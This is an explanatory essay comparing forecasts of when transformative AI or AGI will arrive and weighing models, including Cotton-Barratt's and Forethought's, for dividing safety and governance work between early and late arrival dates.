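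Superforecasters also expect AGI sooner than they did. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. Just over a quarter of the probability they gave to AGI this century fell before 2050, whereas LEAP's superforecasters now put half of theirs before 2047. The comparison is rough because the tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, while LEAP used its own definition.

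Forecasts have also moved later, and Kokotajlo's have moved both earlier and later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the dates in the group's scenario of rapid AI progress were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it, but not by the time it was published. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo then wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that the group's dates had moved slightly later again. His median for the Automated Coder reached late 2029 before it returned to mid-2028 in April 2026. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Three months later he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely, and Lifland had moved his median from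 about 2030 to 2027.

Progress in 2025 gave some reason for the move to later dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, and that such progress might have meant an eight-hour task horizon by August. Horizons did grow faster than before, doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but he saw no very large jump.

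Hassabis's estimate moved earlier. According to Tom's Guide, he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take the technology more seriously, so his dates may not be pure forecasts. News outlets also disagree about his earlier figures, according to the Free Press Journal.

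### What the recent record shows

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks anyone who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

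| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
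| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | apparently September 2026, though not yet formally validated |

*AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point, even though many readers had thought the scenario extreme. Overall, however, events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

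These results are a reason to give less weight to forecasters who expected slow progress, but they don't settle when AI will transform the world. Todd was partly grading his own forecasts, and his questions were mostly about benchmark scores and company revenue, which have grown fastest. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A panel member could have been badly wrong about FrontierMath and still be right about 2050. Nobody has tested superforecasters on questions that take decades to resolve.

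The choice of forecasters also affects the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at 421 people who made predictions for that year. Most came through a newsletter and posts on X by the group AI Digest. They tended to be junior and to expect human-level machines very soon, so their average is weak evidence of what the whole field believes.

### The case for a late date, and the reply

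Ord's main reason for a median as late as 2038 is that nobody knows how far AI still has to go. AI keeps saturating benchmarks, but there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Even if METR's trend continued exactly, it would not give a date for AGI, because no one knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. In August Lifland and colleagues wrote that their original method had "huge weaknesses". One was that they did not know which time horizon would correspond to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They have since added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

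Mathematics shows how new layers can appear. Until the twentieth century, Ord says, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, and software later took over most of the algebra. If AI now takes over proofs, someone still has to decide which questions are worth asking and to invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. Ord thinks that AI has not yet shown it can do this, but that it may learn to.

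He also doubts that reinforcement learning will work as well on tasks whose results a computer cannot check. For example, an AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Growth in computing power may slow, and each year's new books and papers add little to the text that companies already use for training. Erdil also objects to the idea of a sudden take-off in AI research, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company with a million automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips for them to use.

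Those who expect an early date reply that the acceleration has already begun. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's findings that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in several ways. Much depends on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. A straight-line projection of research taste gives July or September 2027. A projection of Anthropic's own ratings of how far AI has automated its research gives late 2027, and one based on employees' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the speed-up they infer from METR's report.

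This is serious evidence, but the agreement between methods adds less support than it seems to, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal records. An error there would shift the results together. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam's data on real tasks inside AI companies also suggest slower growth. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report, and that many of those now revising their dates should have done so months ago.

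The evidence for early automation of AI research is much stronger than it was a year ago. Ord's doubts are most persuasive about the next stage, when AI must learn skills that no computer can score and then people must trust it enough to let it use them. There is very little evidence about that stage so far.

### Why Ord recommends a broad timeline

Ord concludes that most people should not commit to either short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree, and many of them rely on experience in fields that no single person can judge. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think that equally capable people are very unlikely to understand the question better, though they do about half the time.

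He then points out that the experts' own forecasts are already wide. In a collection of timelines that Epoch AI published in 2023, every 80% interval spanned at least fifty years. He suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, meaning an average of their probabilities, would be a reasonable view. If three forecasters give transformative AI a 60%, 25% and 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a mixture with equal weights gives it 30%. Someone impressed by the first forecaster's record might use weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, which would raise the figure to 38.5%. A fairly large change in whom she trusts moves the result by 8.5 percentage points.

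Averaging forecasts makes sense only if they are all of the same thing. Mixing a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher with LEAP's date for AGI would widen the distribution merely because the questions differ. Old forecasts also need some adjustment for later news. Ord's median predates METR's November report, and a wide distribution can still shift earlier.

The AI Futures Project's latest revision supports his case for humility. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one its forecasters now infer from METR's report. The surprise is a reason to expect AI sooner, but also to doubt that anyone's model, including the revised one, is good enough for a narrow forecast.

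Ord then divides Kokotajlo's distribution, as it stood in March 2026, by US presidential term.

| When transformative AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for it would ignore 65% of the probability. It would be unprepared if transformative AI came sooner and would miss the chance to do slower work if it came later. After November's revision, Kokotajlo would presumably put much more than 28% in the current term, but the argument against planning for only one period would still apply.

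Ord thinks ministers could make two mistakes when they hear that experts are unsure. One is to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as usual because some experts expect no eruption. A sensible town would prepare an evacuation in case the volcano erupts soon and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts later. The other mistake is to wait until the date becomes clear, which probably won't happen until the events are under way and only hasty, blunt measures are left.

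Ord recommends hedging by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone suggests, because that is when the world will be least prepared. For example, a foundation that thinks early arrival is 20% likely would be hedging if it spent 35% of its budget on that case. Spending 90% would be a bet that leaves it with little to show for its money in the other 80% of cases. Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging, though he admits that no one knows how all their effort is divided, and Greenblatt disputes his view. Zvi, whose own dates are much earlier, also rejects plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

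Plans made for today's world may not suit a later one, which is another reason not to bet everything on an early date. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. Between Ord's writing and 2035, there will be two more presidential elections. The same number of years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, a financial crash could have removed today's leading AI companies. US export controls might have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could have cut the West off from its largest chip supplier. Unemployment could be above 10%, which would make voters far more willing to restrict AI. Ord does not predict any of these events, but a plan that works only if none of them happens, or only if today's officials and executives are still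 in place, is a poor plan for 2035.

### The danger of publishing a single year

People who warn about AI may also have lost much of their credibility by 2035 if they spent the 2020s saying that transformative AI was about to arrive. Ord thinks that publishing a single year makes this more likely. Forecasters may mean the year as a median or a mode, but most people treat it as a deadline and feel free to dismiss the forecaster once it passes.

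From the start, many news outlets reported the title year of *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though its authors meant it to illustrate an important early scenario. When Kokotajlo moved his dates back, the Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, made the change sound like a move from one fixed date to another. In the headline of its November update, the group says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". In the text, it gives only a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and only if nobody deliberately slows development. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, few people will remember those qualifications.

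Predicting a year without defining the event is even worse. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027", and Jason Lee points out that the report never defines what would count. Benaich scores his predictions every year, and judged two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But he can't score this one fairly until he defines AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" true or false. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but argued that the forecast was unlikely to come true and called for intermediate predictions that people could check earlier. A useful forecast states the threshold, the condition and at least three dates, such as the dates by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 10%, 50% and 90%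 likely.

### Correcting for the chance of finishing too late

A planner needs such a distribution to work out how much a slow project loses to the chance that AI arrives first. Suppose that a project does an amount of good *V* if it pays off before transformative AI arrives, and none if it pays off later. The basic rule for choosing under an uncertain timeline then becomes very simple, because the good is zero for every arrival date before the payoff and *V* for every date after it:

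value of the project = *V* × P(AI arrives after the payoff)

Ord applies this to writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time for another. It takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, and wait for it to be published and have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI timelines. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the risk of being late.

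The answer depends heavily on the forecast. To be worth writing, the book must be at least a certain number of times as valuable as a quick project. The last column of the next table shows that number, assuming the quick project is sure to produce its benefits in time.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival within five years | Share of the book's value left | Times as valuable as the quick project |
|---|---|---|---|
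| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 (median 2030) | about 50% | about 50% | 2 |
| An invented forecast for someone persuaded by the November update | 80% | 20% | 5 |

For someone who shares Ord's forecast, the correction seldom changes the choice, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. In the last row it will often reverse the choice, though a book with ten times the impact of the quick project before the correction would still be worth twice as much after it. For options that take five to ten years, Ord guesses that the best one would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

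The correction overstates the value of projects whose benefits build up gradually. Ord's forecast gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and 50% within twelve. Suppose the chance rises evenly between those points, and the book takes five years and then does an equal amount of good in each of the next seven. It would keep about 65% of its value, because AI might arrive when the book had done only part of its good. Delays also reduce a project's value. If all the good came at once but the book took seven years instead of five, it would keep about 71%.

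In other ways the correction is too harsh. An author can influence people through talks and drafts long before publication, and some work remains useful after AI has begun to change the world. The formula also gives a project the same value for every arrival date after it pays off, though Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later. He thinks this difference can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

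Finally, the correction assumes that no one can change the arrival date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a treaty or law that slowed development would push its dates back. A five-year campaign for such a law might look hopeless on the invented forecast above. But if even its early stages persuaded companies to slow down, the campaign and every other slow project would be more likely to finish in time.

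## Why might work aimed at an early arrival be worth more than its probability suggests?

A slow project loses value because AI may arrive before it produces results. Quick work aimed at an early arrival has the separate advantage that few other people will have time to do it. In 2014 and 2015, when most specialists thought human-level AI was decades away, Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to work out how much this advantage matters.

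In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord considered when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He began with a reason to wait, arguing that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that the danger lay in another part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades ahead had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

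Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early. Course setting, or finding out whether a field is heading in the right direction, improves all the work that follows. So does self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better. Growth also compounds, so money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work, until most of those who are easily interested have joined. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order, as builders cannot start the tenth storey before the ninth. Ord was least certain of this last reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

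He therefore recommended more general work over the next decade and more specific research in the decades after. Money, influence and advocates can go to whichever danger turns out to matter, so they lose less of their value when it is hard to see far ahead. He made an exception for early research that helps a field choose its direction, win academic respect or attract money. But his advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while leading AI researchers said 2050. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and his own median is now 2038. By his reasoning, a lot of specific work that was premature in 2014 is no longer premature.

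A reader of the essay raised a point that Ord had left out. If AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the first 20, then one person's research is a larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10. Another reader replied that the effects cancel, because whoever does the easy work first leaves harder work for others. That is right about a single deadline, since the order in which people solve the problems makes little difference to the total, but it doesn't apply to a comparison of two deadlines. If AI arrives in 10 years instead of 50, the people who would have worked on the problem in the following 40 years can't contribute.

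### Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this point. He compared the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI first arrives within 20 years (S, for "soon") with the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years away (L, for "later"). "Soon" here means by 2035, so it covers much more than an arrival within five years. He left out arrival after 2085 because work done now would probably matter less in that case.

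The model treats the difficulty of the problem as unknown. Suppose the problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and is equally likely to need between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Raising the total work from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds a third to the chance of success. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds another third, but takes ten times as much additional work. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work *r*, so one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*. In this example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100, and a tenth of that when the total is 1,000. Cotton-Barratt had argued in an earlier post that the returns to work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often follow roughly this pattern.

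The value of an extra unit of work on S, relative to one on L, is then:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*n*(S)/*n*(L)] × [*r*(L)/*r*(S)]

- *p* is the probability of having to face the problem.
- *n* is how relevant a unit of work done now will be, after allowing for nearsightedness.
- *r* is all the relevant work, past and future, that the problem will receive before the solution is needed. It appears upside down because more total work makes an extra unit less valuable.

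Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though the researchers thought AI was more than four times as likely to arrive later.

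### The growth model

The direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this assumption and built another model at the opposite extreme. In the growth model, work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more people and money. If a project raises all the work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 100 units or 100,000, so the date of the deadline drops out. The value of an extra unit depends instead on how much it raises the total in percentage terms, and it does so most where people have done least so far. If *h* is the work already done:

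*v*(S)/*v*(L) = [*p*(S)/*p*(L)] × [*h*(L)/*h*(S)]

The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the sooner one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable, which reverses the ranking.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between the models. The growth model favours the later problem too much, because in it the field grows exponentially for up to 70 years without levelling off. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value, so an unusually good opportunity on one problem would often beat an ordinary one on the other. He also thought that work on the later problem is useful mainly for the further work it attracts, and that people should design it with that in mind. He weakly favoured more work on the soon problem.

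### How much depends on the estimates

The researchers disagreed widely about every ratio.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(S)/*p*(L), probability | eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(S)/*n*(L), relevance of present work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| *r*(L)/*r*(S), total work | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(L)/*h*(S), work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

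In the direct-value model, the lowest estimates together give 0.12 and the highest give 153. In the growth model, the lowest give 0.17 and the highest give 17. These combinations are extreme, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

A single estimate of future work can also mislead, because the direct-value model depends on the average of 1/*r*. Suppose the later problem is equally likely to receive 10 units of work or 1,000. It would receive 505 units on average, but the average of 1/*r* is 0.0505, the same as if it were certain to receive about 20 units. If there is a real chance that interest in AI safety collapses, work on a late arrival is more valuable than the expected size of the field suggests.

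The assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work matters at least as much as the estimates. If the chance rose with the square root instead, the tenfold difference in *r* would contribute a factor of only about 3.2, and the direct-value model would give 1.04, nearly a tie.

Some problems also need a minimum amount of work. As another Global Priorities Project post points out, a task that contains 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work takes at least that many, however lucky the researchers are with the rest. If AI arrives so early that the field can manage only 600, one more unit adds nothing to the chance of finishing. That problem would be a poor place to add another person, even if few people are working on it.

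### What today's forecasts do to the ratio

If the other medians stay fixed, work on the soon problem is worth more whenever *p*(S)/*p*(L) is above 1/15 in the direct-value model, or above 1/3 in the growth model. For someone certain that AI will arrive in one of the two periods, these thresholds correspond to a 6% and a 25% chance that it arrives in the first.

Forecasts have changed a lot since 2015. Ord's distribution in *Broad Timelines*, for Forethought, has a median of 12 years from now and puts 10% of the probability more than a century away. At least 50% therefore falls within 20 years and at most 40% between 20 and 70 years, so the ratio of the first to the second is at least 1.25. The table applies the 2015 medians to this figure and to two others that use a five-year cut-off.

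| Forecast | "Soon" | "Later" | *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 2015 | within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 20 years | 20 to 70 years | at least 1.25 | at least 19 | at least 3.8 |
| Ord, 2026 | within 5 years | any later date | 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2026, for full automation of AI R&D | within 5 years | any later date | 1 | 15 | 3 |

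With the original cut-off, the soon problem now wins easily under both models. But the main disagreement among people who plan for AI today is whether to aim at the next few years, so a five-year cut-off makes more sense. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, which makes his ratio 0.25, almost the same as the Oxford researchers' ratio in 2015. At that ratio, the two models again give different answers. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives even odds of full automation of AI R&D within five years, and both models imply that he should aim early.

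The last two rows are only rough, because they use ratios that the researchers estimated for other periods and a much smaller field. The ratio for total work, for example, depends on how fast the field grows. If the field did the same amount of work every year, a deadline 20 years away would receive four times as much new work as one five years away. If the amount grew by 20% a year, the later deadline would receive 25 times as much. The relevance of present work has probably shifted in favour of an early arrival, because AI that arrives within five years is likely to resemble the systems that researchers can already study.

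The ratio of work already done is harder to guess, and it may have reversed. Many safety researchers now work on existing language models, and Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk are already betting on an early arrival. If they have done three times as much work for an early arrival as for a late one, then *h*(L)/*h*(S) is 1/3, and an early focus is better in the growth model only if an early arrival is more than 75% likely. Even Greenblatt's forecast would then favour work on a late arrival, by three to one.

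Others doubt that early arrival gets so much attention. One reader of Ord's Forethought essay objected that most research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be plenty of time, and that almost none of it addresses how to solve those problems if AI came soon. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort goes to each period. Until someone does, claims about which periods are neglected will rest mostly on impressions.

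### Five hundred people and two dates

Early dates deserve extra effort even if the field never grows, because everyone can still turn to the later date if the early one passes. Suppose that in 2023 a planner has 500 people and thinks AI equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If the planner puts 250 people on each date and AI hasn't arrived by 2033, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043. The early date will then have received 2,500 person-years of work and the late one 7,500. To give each date 5,000, the planner must put everyone on 2033 first.

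Equal totals are also the best outcome here if returns are logarithmic. More generally, the planner should divide all 10,000 person-years between the two dates in proportion to their probabilities. If she thinks 2033 is only 20% likely, it should get 2,000 person-years. These must all come from the first decade, when she has 5,000 to assign, so 40% of her people in that decade should prepare for a date she thinks is 20% likely. If she expects 1,000 people in the second decade, that share rises to 60%.

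The result depends on the gap between the dates. If they were 2033 and 2036, only three years would remain after the first, and 65% of the people, rather than all of them, would need to work on 2033 to make the totals equal. The example also assumes that work for one date doesn't help with the other, and that work for 2043 is just as useful if it starts in 2033.

### Greenblatt's objection to Ord

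Greenblatt agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people, or at least the majority of the most capable, should still focus on an early arrival. In his comment on the Forethought essay, he puts the chance of full automation of AI R&D at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He doesn't think other experts' views should make his estimates much later. He also believes work has more leverage if AI arrives early, for reasons that include neglectedness.

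Another reason is that the conditions of an early arrival are easier to predict, because less will have changed by then. This is Ord's nearsightedness argument. In 2014 it was a reason to delay specific research, but for anyone who expects AI within five years it is a reason to do that research now. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about concrete, nearby situations.

He also expects an early arrival to be more dangerous and thinks most work achieves more when the danger is greater. Delaney's version of this argument is that if the overall chance of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early dates. Suppose an early arrival is 20% likely and would bring a 40% risk, while a later arrival is 80% likely and would bring a 5% risk. The early dates then account for 8 percentage points of risk and the later ones for 4.

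However, people cannot always reduce a large risk. Delaney mentions a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as effort increases. The curve is steepest at 50%, so extra work achieves most when success and failure are equally likely. If the risk is 50% with an early arrival and 10% with a late one, a unit of work does 2.8 times as much good in the early case. If the risks are instead 95% and 50%, it does 5.3 times as much good in the late case. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may therefore do better to prepare for a late one. Greenblatt acknowledges that his conclusion is sensitive to his views on risk.

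His last argument is that work designed for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival helps less if AI comes early. Methods for supervising AI systems and rules for the leading companies would probably still be useful in 2040, whereas a programme for school pupils would do little by 2029.

Even a modest difference in how much each kind of work helps with the other problem can change the ranking. In the growth model, with the 2015 medians, a unit of work on the soon problem is worth 0.66 if a unit on the later problem is worth 1. Suppose soon-focused work also counts as half a unit on the later problem, but later-focused work counts as only a tenth of a unit on the soon one. Soon-focused work is then worth 1.16 in total and later-focused work 1.07. If each counted as half a unit on the other problem, later-focused work would stay ahead,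 by 1.33 to 1.16. Greenblatt's view of how well early work transfers comes from his own experience, and a new way of building AI could make much of today's safety research obsolete.

The counterargument he takes most seriously is that efforts to make the future better even if no takeover happens may have more leverage if AI comes late. He is unconvinced, though very unsure.

Delaney weighs a similar list of arguments, finds those for an early focus a bit stronger, and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline. On Ord's forecast that would be about 2033, only five years before the median. Delaney calls the rule simplistic, since people in different jobs should aim at different dates.

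Fear of looking foolish may distort these choices, though it isn't clear in which direction. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it kept people from preparing for early arrival, since few would want to spend twenty years preparing for something that, in hindsight, was never going to happen on time. By July 2026 Ord had the opposite worry, according to the podcast interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He worried that people avoid slow projects that are good bets because they imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work pointless. Ord replies that feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not make the decision wrong.

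### Can work for a late arrival wait?

The case for an early focus relies heavily on option value, the benefit of being able to change plans later. People who focus on an early arrival can switch to slower projects once it becomes clear that AI is far away, but if AI arrives soon, nobody can go back and do the urgent work. Delaney accepts this argument but notes that some slow work, such as building a community or negotiating certain international agreements, cannot be rushed at the end.

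Suppose a treaty needs ten years of negotiations, each building on the last. If they begin in 2026 they finish in 2036, and if everyone waits until 2031 to see whether AI comes early, they finish in 2041. The delay matters only if AI arrives between 2036 and 2041. On Ord's forecast, a treaty started now has about a 59% chance of being ready before AI arrives. Waiting cuts that to about 37% if the yearly chance of arrival stays the same after his median date, so the treaty loses more than a third of its expected value. In return, the negotiators have five years for urgent work, and there is a one in five chance that AI arrives before the 2031 start date.

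An early start may not require many people, though. The steps in serial work must follow one another, so adding staff hardly speeds it up. Suppose that preparing for 2043 in the 500-person example includes 15 years of successive steps, which 20 people can carry out. Those 20 must start in 2028. By 2033 they will have used 100 of the 5,000 person-years available in the first decade, and the rest can still go to preparing for the early date. The need for serial work is therefore a good reason to start some projects for a late arrival now, but a weak reason to give them half of the field's people.

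The growth of a research field is harder to postpone without losing much. A field that grows by 20% a year and starts five years late will be only 40% as large at any later date as it would have been, as long as there are still interested people to recruit. The loss is greatest if AI arrives while the field is still growing, and small if the field would have reached full size by then even with the late start.

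Ord accepts that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he rejects the advice to avoid projects that take longer than a year or two, because a slow project with ten times the impact of the alternative would still be well ahead after discounting for the chance that it finishes too late. He wants the field to cover every plausible period, though each person can specialise in one.

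The case for early work is weakest for specific research on AI systems that may not exist for fifteen years. Multiplier points out that more people will be able to do such research later, and that anyone who does it now has to guess what those systems will be like.

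## What speaks for work aimed at a later arrival?

People who argue for work aimed at an early arrival usually compare how much one more person could lower the risk of an AI takeover at each date. They less often consider how much the world would gain by avoiding the takeover. If humanity kept control of AI in 2027 but a small group then used it to seize power permanently, the work that prevented the takeover would have done much less good than you would expect from the drop in risk alone. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill build on this point in a January 2026 research note for Forethought, which they describe as rough, and argue that later dates have advantages people often overlook.

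### Three dates for full automation of AI R&D

Taylor and MacAskill compare three scenarios, in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI. Most industries and governments have hardly adopted AI by then, and no binding international agreement covers it. The safety community has plenty of money but little time to spend it. Capabilities rise very fast, mainly through better software, so one company or government is more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it.

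By 2035, AI at today's level will have had years to spread through the economy. An American project will probably still lead, though it may belong to the government or to a company that now trails, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. The safety community will have had almost twenty more years to learn and grow, but it may struggle to spend its money well if the field is crowded or the important work has moved to China.

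Takeoff will probably be slower if AI arrives later. AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs and more chip production. Software feedback is the fastest of the three and will probably be automated first, so a later takeoff is more likely to depend on chips. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, progress will be slow both before and after full automation. A slow takeoff gives institutions warning and lets them use human-level AI to work on their problems while people still control it.

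### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

The Forethought note distinguishes two ways to improve the long-run future. Takeover impact comes from lowering the risk of an AI takeover. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups that rely on AI. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale where a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *K*. A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the gain from an action:

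gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P*₀ and *K*₀ are the values without the action, and *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the values with it. Suppose an action raises *P* from 0.80 to 0.82 and *K* from 0.20 to 0.21. Its takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and its trajectory impact is 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082. The total is 0.0122, which equals (0.82 × 0.21) − (0.80 × 0.20).

The impact of each kind of work is therefore multiplied by a term that depends on how well other people solve the other problem. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point does twice as much good at a date when *K* is 0.3 as at a date when it is 0.15. Trajectory work achieves nothing if a takeover happens, so it is worth more at dates when humanity is likely to keep control.

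### What the future is worth at each date

To estimate *K*, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible. They each estimate four chances, every one of them conditional on no takeover and on success in the rows above it:

- Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all the world's resources in the next century or so.
- No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or badly damages civilisation.
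- Enough of the people with power start with values that would lead to a near-best future after good reflection.
- Society avoids failures of reflection, such as fixing its values too early, and failures of aggregation, in which people with different values cannot strike bargains that would satisfy most of them.

They set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all of this has gone well, at 1 for every date. Multiplying the other four chances gives *K*. The last row of the table repeats the multiplication.

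| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
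| *K* as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| *K* recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. On her figures, this makes a future without takeover worth 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times. MacAskill's ratio changes only from 1.58 to 1.62. Both still rank 2035 first, but MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

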